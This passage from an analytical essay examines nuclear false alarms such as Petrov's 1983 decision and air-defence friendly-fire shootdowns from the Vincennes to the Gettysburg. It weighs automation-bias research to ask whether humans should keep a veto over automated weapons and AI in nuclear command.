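| Soviet Union, January 1978 | Missiles from China | Until about 7 minutes before predicted impact | Army command centre called it off | Alarm reached the General Staff |
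| Soviet Union, March 1979 | An American missile | Unknown | Unknown | No launch procedure |
| United States, 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile | Minutes | No second radar track; impact time passed | Threat assessment conference |
| United States, 9 November 1979 | 1,400 missiles | 8 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Fighters and president's command plane took off |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | 2 to 2,020 missiles, varying by post | 33 minutes to the end of the alert | Sensors showed nothing; displays disagreed | Bomber engines started; one command plane took off |
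| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Five missiles | Petrov decided in minutes; up to 23 to be sure | Petrov's report, then empty radar screens | Alarm apparently reached the General Staff |
| Russia, January 1995 | One missile like a Trident | About 10 minutes | The rocket's path, probably also satellites | Disputed |

Forden compares the alarms of November 1979, June 1980, 1983 and 1995, and credits satellites with settling all but the 1983 alarm, which a satellite had caused. When a working sensor contradicts a warning, a person has to check the sensor and believe it, and a rule can cover much of that. SAC adopted such a rule after June 1980. Its duty officer had been required to alert the bombers on any sign of a missile attack, but now he usually had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. A computer could make the same comparison. The American alarms are therefore strong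 evidence for independent sensors, but they are little help in judging what an officer can do without them.

### Would another officer have rejected the alarm?

Imbrie and Buchanan, in *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, call it "sheer luck" that Petrov was on duty. They rely on his belief that most of his colleagues, trained to obey, would have acted differently. Petrov knew these men, but none of them had to decide that night, so he could only predict what they would have done.

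Soviet officers did not always obey orders from their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig recounts that about thirty centres received it, from the central command post down to the missile divisions. Only one, at division level, put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

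The alert order was probably easier to reject than Petrov's alarm. A commander who wrongly ignored it would have left his unit at lower readiness for a while, whereas a wrong answer from Petrov could have left the leaders less time to decide. The commanders may also have telephoned one another, in which case they made far fewer than thirty independent decisions.

The one division that obeyed also matters. If each of thirty officers independently has a 29 in 30 chance of rejecting a false order, there is a 64% chance that at least one will obey. That is tolerable if obeying only raises one unit's readiness, but disastrous if any of the thirty could fire on his own. A system that requires several officers to agree before it acts can withstand a few who obey a false order.

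Petrov's colleagues presumably shared some of his reasons for doubt, such as the system's poor reputation, so another officer at Serpukhov-15 would probably have doubted the alarm too. But he might not have told his superiors within a few minutes that it was false, because the protocol favoured trusting the computer. He might instead have passed the warning on without comment and left the army's command centre to judge it.

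### What a perfect record can prove

Simple probability shows how reassuring a long series of false alarms without a launch should be. If an officer has a fixed chance *p* of rejecting each false alarm, and the alarms are independent, his chance of rejecting *n* in a row is *p*ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect record over *n* alarms rules out any value of *p* for which *p*ⁿ is below 0.05.

| False alarms, all rejected | Lowest success rate the record still allows |
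|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 147 | 98% |
| 299 | 99% |

Petrov's single success is compatible with an officer who would get it right only one time in twenty. The dozen or so publicly known alarms, if they were all comparable, would allow a success rate as low as 78%. There were 147 American conferences about possible threats in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater covered. Even if every one had been a false alarm that officers correctly rejected, the true success rate could still have been as low as 98%. At about 98 conferences a year, that would allow two mistakes a year, although a mistake by one duty officer would not have started a war.

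The larger totals also combine very different tasks. Most officers in the American cases could consult another sensor, and several people usually shared the decision. The argument for human vetoes under time pressure depends on cases in which one person rejected a machine's warning without such help, and among the well-documented alarms only Petrov's clearly fits that description.

Another problem is that more cases of this kind would not show whether officers would recognise a real attack. No early-warning officer has ever faced one, so an officer who disbelieved every alarm out of habit would also have a perfect record. Judging an officer properly requires knowing both the share of false alarms he rejects and the share of real attacks he recognises, and a record of only false alarms cannot directly measure the second.

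Rejecting a false alarm can even count slightly against an officer's skill. Suppose half of all officers are skilled, rejecting 95% of false alarms and recognising 90% of real attacks, while the other half reject every alarm. An examiner who knows nothing about an officer should give him a 50% chance of being skilled. After he has rejected twenty false alarms in a row, that chance falls to about 26%, because a skilled officer would have believed at least one of them nearly two times in three. These proportions are invented, but the effect appears whenever some officers reject alarms out of habit.

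Hart and Goldwater noticed part of this problem in 1980. They praised the controllers for recognising bad data on 3 June, but asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data in the system. An exercise can test this if the officers do not know it is one, but it then risks becoming a false alarm, as the demonstration in the Far East did.

### Secrecy and survivorship

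Governments have kept many false alarms secret for years. SAC and the Pentagon concealed the 1961 alarm for months, partly because officials feared the public would think the country had nearly gone to war over an error. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm for decades, and Odom's memo about the Oregon radar stayed classified until 2013. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of the times its computers sent out false data, so nobody can check its estimate of two or three a year.

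Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now public, despite the lack of documents. Secrecy could distort the record in either direction, because armed forces have reason to hide cases in which officers believed a false alarm and little reason to publicise the many in which officers rejected one without fuss. Petrov's story became famous because it was dramatic, so it is a poor guide to ordinary false alarms. The cases described here are all American, Soviet or Russian, so they don't show how officers in other nuclear states have handled false alarms.

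The record of false alarms is also subject to survivorship bias. If a false alarm had set off a full nuclear war, few people would be left to study the record. Historians will therefore find no such war in it, whether the safeguards were excellent or we were merely lucky. This makes the absence of a catastrophe weaker evidence of safety than it would be for aircraft, since investigators are still alive to count the crashes.

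Smaller mistakes may be the more informative part of the record because survivorship bias does not hide them. The division obeyed a false alert order, SAC started its bombers' engines twice in four days, and the command plane took off after officers had decided there was no attack. People accepted false information often enough to cause these steps, and other people or sensors stopped the errors from going further.

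### Were these close calls?

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, holds that writers have overstated how close the famous incidents came to nuclear war. American officials have made the same argument about their own alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June 1980 alarms brought the United States close to war, because people had corrected the machines' errors. The defence site Warrior Maven, a partisan source, calls the claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated. It stresses that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, a fact that comes from the Senate report.

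Some of the best-known stories look less reliable after examination. In his memoirs Robert Gates, a former CIA director, described Odom waking Brzezinski at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that it was a false alarm. But Forden places that day's alarm shortly before nine in the morning. The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the story better, because it began before half past two in the morning, the screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, and Odom monitored the conference call. Gates may have given the wrong date for a real conversation. The detail about Yeltsin's briefcase has also become doubtful.

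Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, draws a different lesson from the same incidents. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he sees false alarms as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof". Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear weapons, also warns against overconfidence. But Podvig cites Pelopidas's 2015 oral-history workshop on the Norwegian rocket when noting that nobody has confirmed the briefcases were used. A researcher can reject the dramatic version of an incident and still think people have learned too little from it.

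Tertrais is more convincing about how close particular alarms came to a launch. In June 1980 the sensors never showed an attack, and in 1983 the Soviet leaders would have had to depart from their own plans to launch. Sagan has the stronger argument about what the safe outcomes prove, because the probabilities above are consistent with a system that fails fairly often. American officials seem to have held both views. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action, but after three incidents in May and June 1980 he also called the situation "very serious".

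A false alarm on one side could also frighten the other. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and go on alert themselves. A defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

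Sagan argues that a false alert could have been much more dangerous if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was unlikely on any one night, but missile launches and false alerts came within three months of each other in 1980, when Soviet submarines fired four missiles in March and the NORAD chip failed in May and June. If the chip had failed during the launches, the sensors would have confirmed that missiles were in the air. Officers could not have used the sensors to dismiss the alarm, as they did in June, until they had worked out where the missiles were going.

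## What happens when people must overrule air-defence systems in seconds or minutes?

In the best-documented cases, air-defence crews could hold fire and had some evidence that the target was harmless, but they fired. Four such mistakes between 1988 and 2020 killed 469 people. The crews had between about ten seconds and four minutes to decide, and some of them believed they were about to be hit. Petrov had more time, was not the target, and had a clue in his alarm that the crews did not have in theirs.

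An air-defence system uses radars, computers and missiles to find and shoot down aircraft or other missiles. Most armed forces also use identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal to an approaching aircraft. A friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically unless it has failed, so a missing reply doesn't prove that the aircraft is hostile.

### Iran Air Flight 655

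On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose Aegis combat system linked its radar, computers and missiles, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

According to the Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to shoot. He was directing a gun battle at the same time.

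When Fogarty's team replayed the tapes of the ship's radar data, they saw the airliner climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet. But men in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, had told Rogers that it was at about 7,800 feet, descending and gaining speed. Aegis had measured the altitude correctly, but the large screens in front of Rogers did not show it, so the operators had to read the numbers from a small display and work out whether the altitude was rising or falling.

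The crew had also decided early that the aircraft was an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. An operator had picked up a military IFF code and linked it to the airliner. Fogarty concluded that the code had probably come from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to receive signals from the airfield after the airliner flew on. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

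Other evidence correctly suggested that the aircraft was civilian. It was inside a commercial air corridor, and someone in the room called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the aircraft to be no threat. He later recalled thinking that the cruiser, with its Aegis system and its intelligence team, must know something he didn't.

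Fogarty's findings on the *Vincennes* do not fit well with Kania's use of it as a case of people trusting a system too much. The crew had a correct machine reading and reported the opposite. Fogarty attributes this to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort what they see to match what they expect. Only the captain of the *Sides* seems to have trusted a machine too much, because he dropped a correct judgement out of respect for a better-equipped ship.

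Rogers had reason to expect an attack. American intelligence had reported F-14s at Bandar Abbas. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired, and the Navy relieved her captain of command. Rogers had first planned to shoot when the approaching aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited until it was about ten miles away.

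### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that can attack aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first, in March 2003, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died.

The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The descending aircraft fitted the computer's broad rules for recognising such missiles. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably failed without warning the pilots. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming for them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

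The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no independent confirmation of the threat and could not see the wider picture of allied aircraft. According to the inquiry, Patriot training had focused on recognising threats in general and less on spotting false alarms. The investigators also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A few more seconds would probably have saved the aircraft, but a crew that believed the display had no reason to think it could wait.

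On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. By his account, the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding to shoot. The crew had only seconds to veto the launch and may not have realised that they needed to.

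The Pentagon's *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005) examined both shootdowns. It credited Patriot with successfully engaging all nine ballistic missiles it attacked, but found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the batteries in Iraq faced nine missiles and about 41,000 allied flights, a ratio of friends to enemies that the report put at about 4,000 to 1.

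John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the mistakes happened because the Army automated the system, gave people the job of supervising it, and then trained them as if supervising were easy. After the war, a senior Army officer had worried about operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

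The 4,000-to-1 ratio counts aircraft, not alarms, so it doesn't show that the crews should have doubted every alarm. Patriot crews fired on nine real missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so when the display led them to fire, the threat was real about four times in five. Crews may also have rejected false alarms that nobody recorded, in which case the display was less reliable than that. On the example figures used earlier for Oko, only about one alarm in 28 would have been real. A Patriot operator who believed every alarm would usually have been right, which makes that habit hard to break.

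### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. The unit used a Tor, a Russian-made mobile system whose launcher carries its own radar.

The final report of Iran's Civil Aviation Organization (2021) attributes the mistake first to a misaligned radar. The crew had moved the launcher without resetting its north reference, so its bearings were wrong by about 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it seemed to approach Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required him to hold fire if he got no answer. He fired within about a minute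 of trying to report, and fired a second missile less than half a minute after the first.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force, said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. That is hard to reconcile with the minute in the official timeline, unless he meant only the last stage. A Canadian government team, which reviewed the evidence for the victims' families in 2021, concluded that the operator had probably decided on his own to launch. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but it faulted Iran for leaving its airspace open and did not accept the Iranian report as a full explanation.

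The operator could have discovered his mistake. Tehran's airport was open, other airliners had left it that morning, and a departing airliner climbs slowly along a standard route. But he would have had to connect these facts with a target that his display showed somewhere else. Unlike the *Vincennes* crew, he was acting on false information from his equipment, although people had caused the error by skipping a setup step.

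### USS *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was coming in to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships in the area. The jet's crew ejected and survived. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, citing the Navy's investigation, that this missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

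The attack that night was real. The strike group had bombed Houthi targets hours earlier, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Much of the equipment that could have identified the jets was in poor condition:

- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.
- The IFF system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
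- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting.
- The radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble of its own.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The system had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and the crew treated "unknown" as hostile partly because they thought Link 16 and IFF were working. A missing IFF reply is stronger evidence of an attack when the equipment works. If a friendly jet fails to reply one time in 20 and an enemy missile never replies, a missing reply multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. If the equipment misses half of all friendly jets, a missing reply only doubles the odds.

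The investigators did not accept the faults as an excuse. The War Zone quotes their conclusion that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. In the Navy, forceful backup means sailors speaking up firmly when a senior officer is about to make a mistake. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so its crew had had little practice working with the carrier's aircraft.

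The delay in ordering a cease-fire is as informative as the decision to fire. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's legal officer saw friendly tracks where the screens had shown a cruise missile, and that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired at it. Published accounts do not explain whether someone vetoed that shot or a delay happened to prevent it.

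The captain, Justin Hodges, lost his command about a month later. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis.

### Kuwait, Denmark and Poland

Less is known about the cause of the worst recent case. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, Kuwait time, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses and gave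 no cause.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter is suspected of the shootdown, but nobody has officially confirmed this. If it is true, a pilot fired, so the case provides little evidence about operators of missile batteries. Without an official account of the displays and the time available, the shootdown is evidence only that such mistakes still happen during real attacks.

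The opposite mistake, a missed attack, had happened in the same country about 21 hours earlier. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes an Associated Press account of a US Army report on Port Shuaiba, where a drone killed six American soldiers. Radar had not detected the drone, and the soldiers had left their bunkers after an "all clear" about 20 minutes before it struck. Nobody has shown that this attack influenced the Kuwaitis who fired the next morning, but any air-defence crew that heard of it knew that a missed attack had just killed six soldiers.

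Danish soldiers protecting Ukrainian pilots at the Borris training area may also have come close to an error on 28 September 2025, when they fired at what they believed was a drone. Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, citing the news agency AFP, reports that flight-tracking data showed a passenger aircraft passing at 2,800 metres. The military first said the soldiers fired about ten minutes later, at an object flying much lower. After witnesses disputed the timing, it revised its report and conceded that the soldiers may have fired as the airliner passed, but not that anyone aimed at it.

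Crews who correctly hold fire leave few records, because there is no wreckage or inquiry. Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland* describes a rare public example of a pilot holding fire, from November 2026. He had permission to fire once he had identified the target, but bad weather prevented him from identifying it, and he did not shoot. Two missiles and a suspected drone fell on Polish territory that day, without injuring anyone. The pilot followed his instructions, but the object he let go was probably hostile.

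The public record of nuclear false alarms contains only alarms that ended well, whereas the air-defence record consists mostly of disasters, so the missing cases distort the two pictures in opposite directions. Nobody can calculate from the air-defence record how often crews wrongly fire when their display shows a threat, because nobody has counted the times they held back. The Patriot figures suggest roughly one mistake per 20,000 allied flights, but almost none of those flights appeared to be a threat, so the low rate doesn't show how often crews err when one does.

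### Six differences from 1983

| | Serpukhov-15, 1983 | USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Flight 752, 2020 | USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes for Petrov, up to half an hour for the leaders | 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute | 10 seconds to about a minute | Unclear; two missiles fired about a minute apart |
| Cost of waiting | Less time for leaders to decide | A hit on the ship | A hit on the battery | A hit on the site or the city | A hit on the ship or the carrier |
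| Base rate of real attack | No nuclear missile attack had ever happened | Gun battle under way; airliners overhead daily | Nine missiles attacked; 41,000 allied flights | Retaliation expected; airport open | Houthi missiles and drones that night; own jets landing |
| Independent confirmation | None until radar could see, about 15 minutes in | Another ship, and correct altitude data on board | None; communications missing | None; command centre did not receive the message | Faulty data link and IFF |
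| Default if nobody acted | Alarm stayed with higher command; no launch | No shot | No shot | No shot | No shot |
| How the alarm looked | Five missiles, too few for a first strike | One aircraft, reported as descending | One missile diving at the radar | One target approaching Tehran | A cruise missile like the earlier ones |

Time is the most obvious difference. A subsonic missile flying at about 280 metres a second that appears 20 nautical miles from a ship arrives in a little over two minutes. In that time the crew have to detect it, identify it, decide and fire, and their own missile has to reach it while it is still far enough from the ship. Petrov needed almost that long to hear the second siren and ask his staff what they could see. But having a few minutes doesn't by itself prevent mistakes. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers had slightly longer than the three minutes that one account gives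 Petrov, and he was worse informed at the end of that time than at the beginning.

Waiting was also more dangerous for the crews than for Petrov. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, radar would have revealed the mistake about ten minutes later. An air-defence crew that wrongly holds fire may be dead before anyone can correct it. The usual rule is to fire only when the probability of an attack exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of a false shot and *M* the harm of a missed attack. With the airliner's 290 dead as *F* and the *Stark*'s 37 dead as *M*, Rogers should have fired only if he was at least 89% sure. But he was not weighing 290 deaths, because he thought the aircraft was a fighter, whether attacking or harmless. For a harmless fighter carrying two people, the threshold would have been about 5%.

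The base rate made the right decision easier for Petrov and harder for most of the crews. No country had ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so even a persuasive alarm was probably false. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had seen real missiles that night and were right to think another was likely, but they were wrong about how many of their own aircraft were still in the air.

The size of the apparent attack matters even more. Petrov's best argument was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Air-defence crews had no equivalent argument, because a single aircraft or missile is a normal attack on a ship or a radar. An officer on the *Gettysburg* could have reasoned as Petrov did and still found a single cruise missile plausible.

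The default outcome when nobody acts complicates the usual argument for vetoes. In four of the five cases in the table, a person had to act before a weapon fired, so doing nothing would have been right. The exception was the battery that shot down Lieutenant White in 2003, if Scharre's account is right. Petrov had no weapon to fire or withhold, and his silence would have left the computer's alarm uncontradicted. On the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, a person had to approve each shot, which is what most people mean by human control, and this protection failed because the person approved the mistaken shots.

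### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show whether a machine's advice causes mistakes, which accident reports cannot do because nobody can rerun an accident without the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft. All the students had instruments that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time.

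Trained professionals have made mistakes similar to the students'. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 airline pilots in a simulator received a false warning of an engine fire that the other instruments did not support. The pilots shut the engine down, although they said in a questionnaire that such a warning alone would not be enough to justify doing so. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. The *Vincennes* crew's memory of a descending aircraft looks similar, and it suggests that more instruments won't always help, since people may misremember the readings as supporting the first warning.

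Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) studied time pressure more directly in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. They tested how 27 pilots responded to ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, and a pilot who picks the wrong one may lose control. One group had no aid, one had a display that showed where the ice was, and one had a display that recommended a response. Accurate aids improved performance, but inaccurate aids made it worse than having no aid. Sarter and Schroeder preferred the display that showed only where the ice was, unless designers could make the recommendations perfectly reliable.

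Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became an engineering professor, applied this research to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argues that once a computer offers a solution, people tend to stop looking for evidence against it, and that time pressure makes this worse. She thinks high levels of automation suit rigid tasks with a low chance of failure. For time-critical military decisions, she recommends keeping the operator actively involved, because the computer will sometimes be wrong in ways its designers did not foresee.

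Time pressure does not always make automation bias more frequent. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not raise that share, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study was small, and the experts did a calm task without fearing for their lives.

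The size of the effect also varies widely. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012) pooled medical studies in *Automation Bias* and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That is far smaller than the effects on Skitka's students and probably a better guide to professionals who have time to think, but neither figure comes from people under attack.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested the public's judgement on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI, and could then change their minds. Trust did not fall steadily with knowledge of AI:

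- People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice.
- People with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it.
- The tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

People's answers also changed with the difficulty of the task and when the aid was described as highly competent. A commander who praises a new system before a crew has used it may therefore make automation bias more likely. The participants were members of the public sitting at computers, so the experiment is better evidence about how trust forms than about how a trained crew would behave. Still, people with a little knowledge of AI deferred the most, which is a reason to doubt that brief training is enough.

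Organisations also shape how much operators trust their systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, and credits the Navy with leaving more judgement to its operators. In December 2024, a month after the paper was published, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down the Super Hornet. The cruiser's equipment was failing and its crew's mistake was partly about which aircraft had landed, so the shootdown does not refute the comparison, but a culture of human judgement did not protect the crew from acting on bad information.

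### The lumberjack effect

The more work an automated system does, the better the routine results and the lower people's workload, but the worse people do when the system fails and they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall."

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, sorting automation by how much of a task it took over, from gathering information, through analysing it, to choosing and carrying out an action. As automation took over more of the task, performance improved in normal operation, but people were less aware of what was going on and performance after a failure got worse. The sharpest loss came when the system moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

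Oko's computer classified what the satellites detected and left the response to people, which was safer than having a system do both. A Patriot in automatic mode classified the target, selected it for engagement and fired. The protocol at Serpukhov-15 blurred this distinction, because it required the duty officer to base his report on the computer's readings.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic routine watched for faults. Participants were supposed to catch the faults the routine missed. They caught 82% of them when the routine's reliability changed every ten minutes, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference disappeared when they had nothing else to do, so people with several tasks seem to stop checking a machine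 that behaves predictably. The captain of the *Vincennes* had several tasks, since he was also fighting gunboats, whereas Petrov had one alarm to judge and was closer to the participants with nothing else to do.

A more reliable aid can let fewer false alarms through even if its operators become less vigilant. Suppose a poor aid is wrong in 10% of its alarms and wary operators catch 82% of those errors. About 18 false alarms then get through for every 1,000 alarms. If a better aid is wrong in 1% and its trusting operators catch only 33% of the errors, about 7 get through. At these catch rates, the better aid reduces the total only if it makes less than about a quarter as many errors as the poor one.

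Some researchers doubt that the effect holds outside the laboratory. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find the predicted trade-off when they tested licensed nuclear-plant operators in full-scale simulators for *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiments had not properly tested it. Both sides could be partly right. Professional crews may keep their skills better than students do, but the experiments show little about how those crews respond when a trusted system errs badly for the first time.

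Petrov distrusted Oko partly because it was new. If the system had earned several years of trust, he might not have hesitated, even though the alarm would have been just as false and the number of missiles just as small. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), which tells his story, lists automation bias among the risks of putting more AI into nuclear command. By this reasoning, the danger is greatest when a system has worked well for so long that nobody on duty remembers it failing.

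Distrust of the equipment was not enough by itself. In June 1980 American officers who knew that their warning equipment was faulty still had bomber crews start their engines. Petrov also needed a reason for doubt from outside the machine, which was his expectation that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles reported. An air-defence operator who trusts his system, sees one plausible target and has a minute to decide has neither advantage.

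## Does the episode justify keeping a human veto in automated weapons?

The 1983 alarm is a good reason to keep people in control of nuclear launch, where a mistaken launch would usually be far worse than a delay, but a poor reason to give an operator a veto over a gun that has seven seconds to stop a missile. People who draw a broader lesson usually argue that a machine in Petrov's place would have failed, as Vladimir Putin did on 1 October 2026.

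Vzglyad quotes him as saying that any algorithm would have seen grounds for an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike. He then made a milder claim, that things could have gone quite differently with AI in the officer's place. Life.ru's *Человек против алгоритма* reports his explanation that people cannot match a machine's ability to analyse a situation almost instantly, but they have intuition and can make non-obvious decisions that turn out to be the only right ones.

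The milder claim is hard to dispute, since some machines would certainly have failed. The claim about any algorithm is wrong. Putin called the strike *otvetno-vstrechnyy*, a term Khromov used for a launch after the first nuclear explosions and Korobushin used for a launch after radar had confirmed the attack. On 26 September 1983 there were no explosions and no radar confirmation, so an algorithm that followed either man's version of the Soviet rules would not have launched. Only an algorithm that launched on the satellites' report alone would have done what Putin described.

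### The job the machine would have had

The Oko computer that failed that night was a detector. It classified sunlight as missiles and had no instructions about when to fire. Petrov's job was to judge whether the detector was right. In Putin's comparison, a machine does that job using only the detector's output, and such a machine would indeed have been useless.

Petrov had more to go on than the alarm itself, above all his expectation that a real attack would be massive. Soviet programmers could have written that expectation into the software in 1983. Oko already sorted alarms by size, so labelling small ones as probable faults would have taken very little extra code.

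Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes a more careful argument than Putin's. It supposes that an AI trained on the doctrines and procedures of the time might have launched. It calls the outcome in Petrov's case "anyone's guess", but later says that an AI-run command centre, or a different officer, would likely have read the five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership or drawn some other wrong conclusion. The later claim is much stronger, and the article gives no evidence for the change. Petrov's best reason for doubt was doctrine he had learned in lectures on American strategy, so a system trained on the same lectures would have had the same clue.

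The article also describes the Cuban missile crisis, in which almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions, but Kennedy chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy. This strongly supports leaving such decisions to leaders who have days to think and the authority to overrule everyone else. It is weak evidence that people are more restrained than machines, because the advisers who recommended the strikes were also people.

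### Simple rules and real alarms

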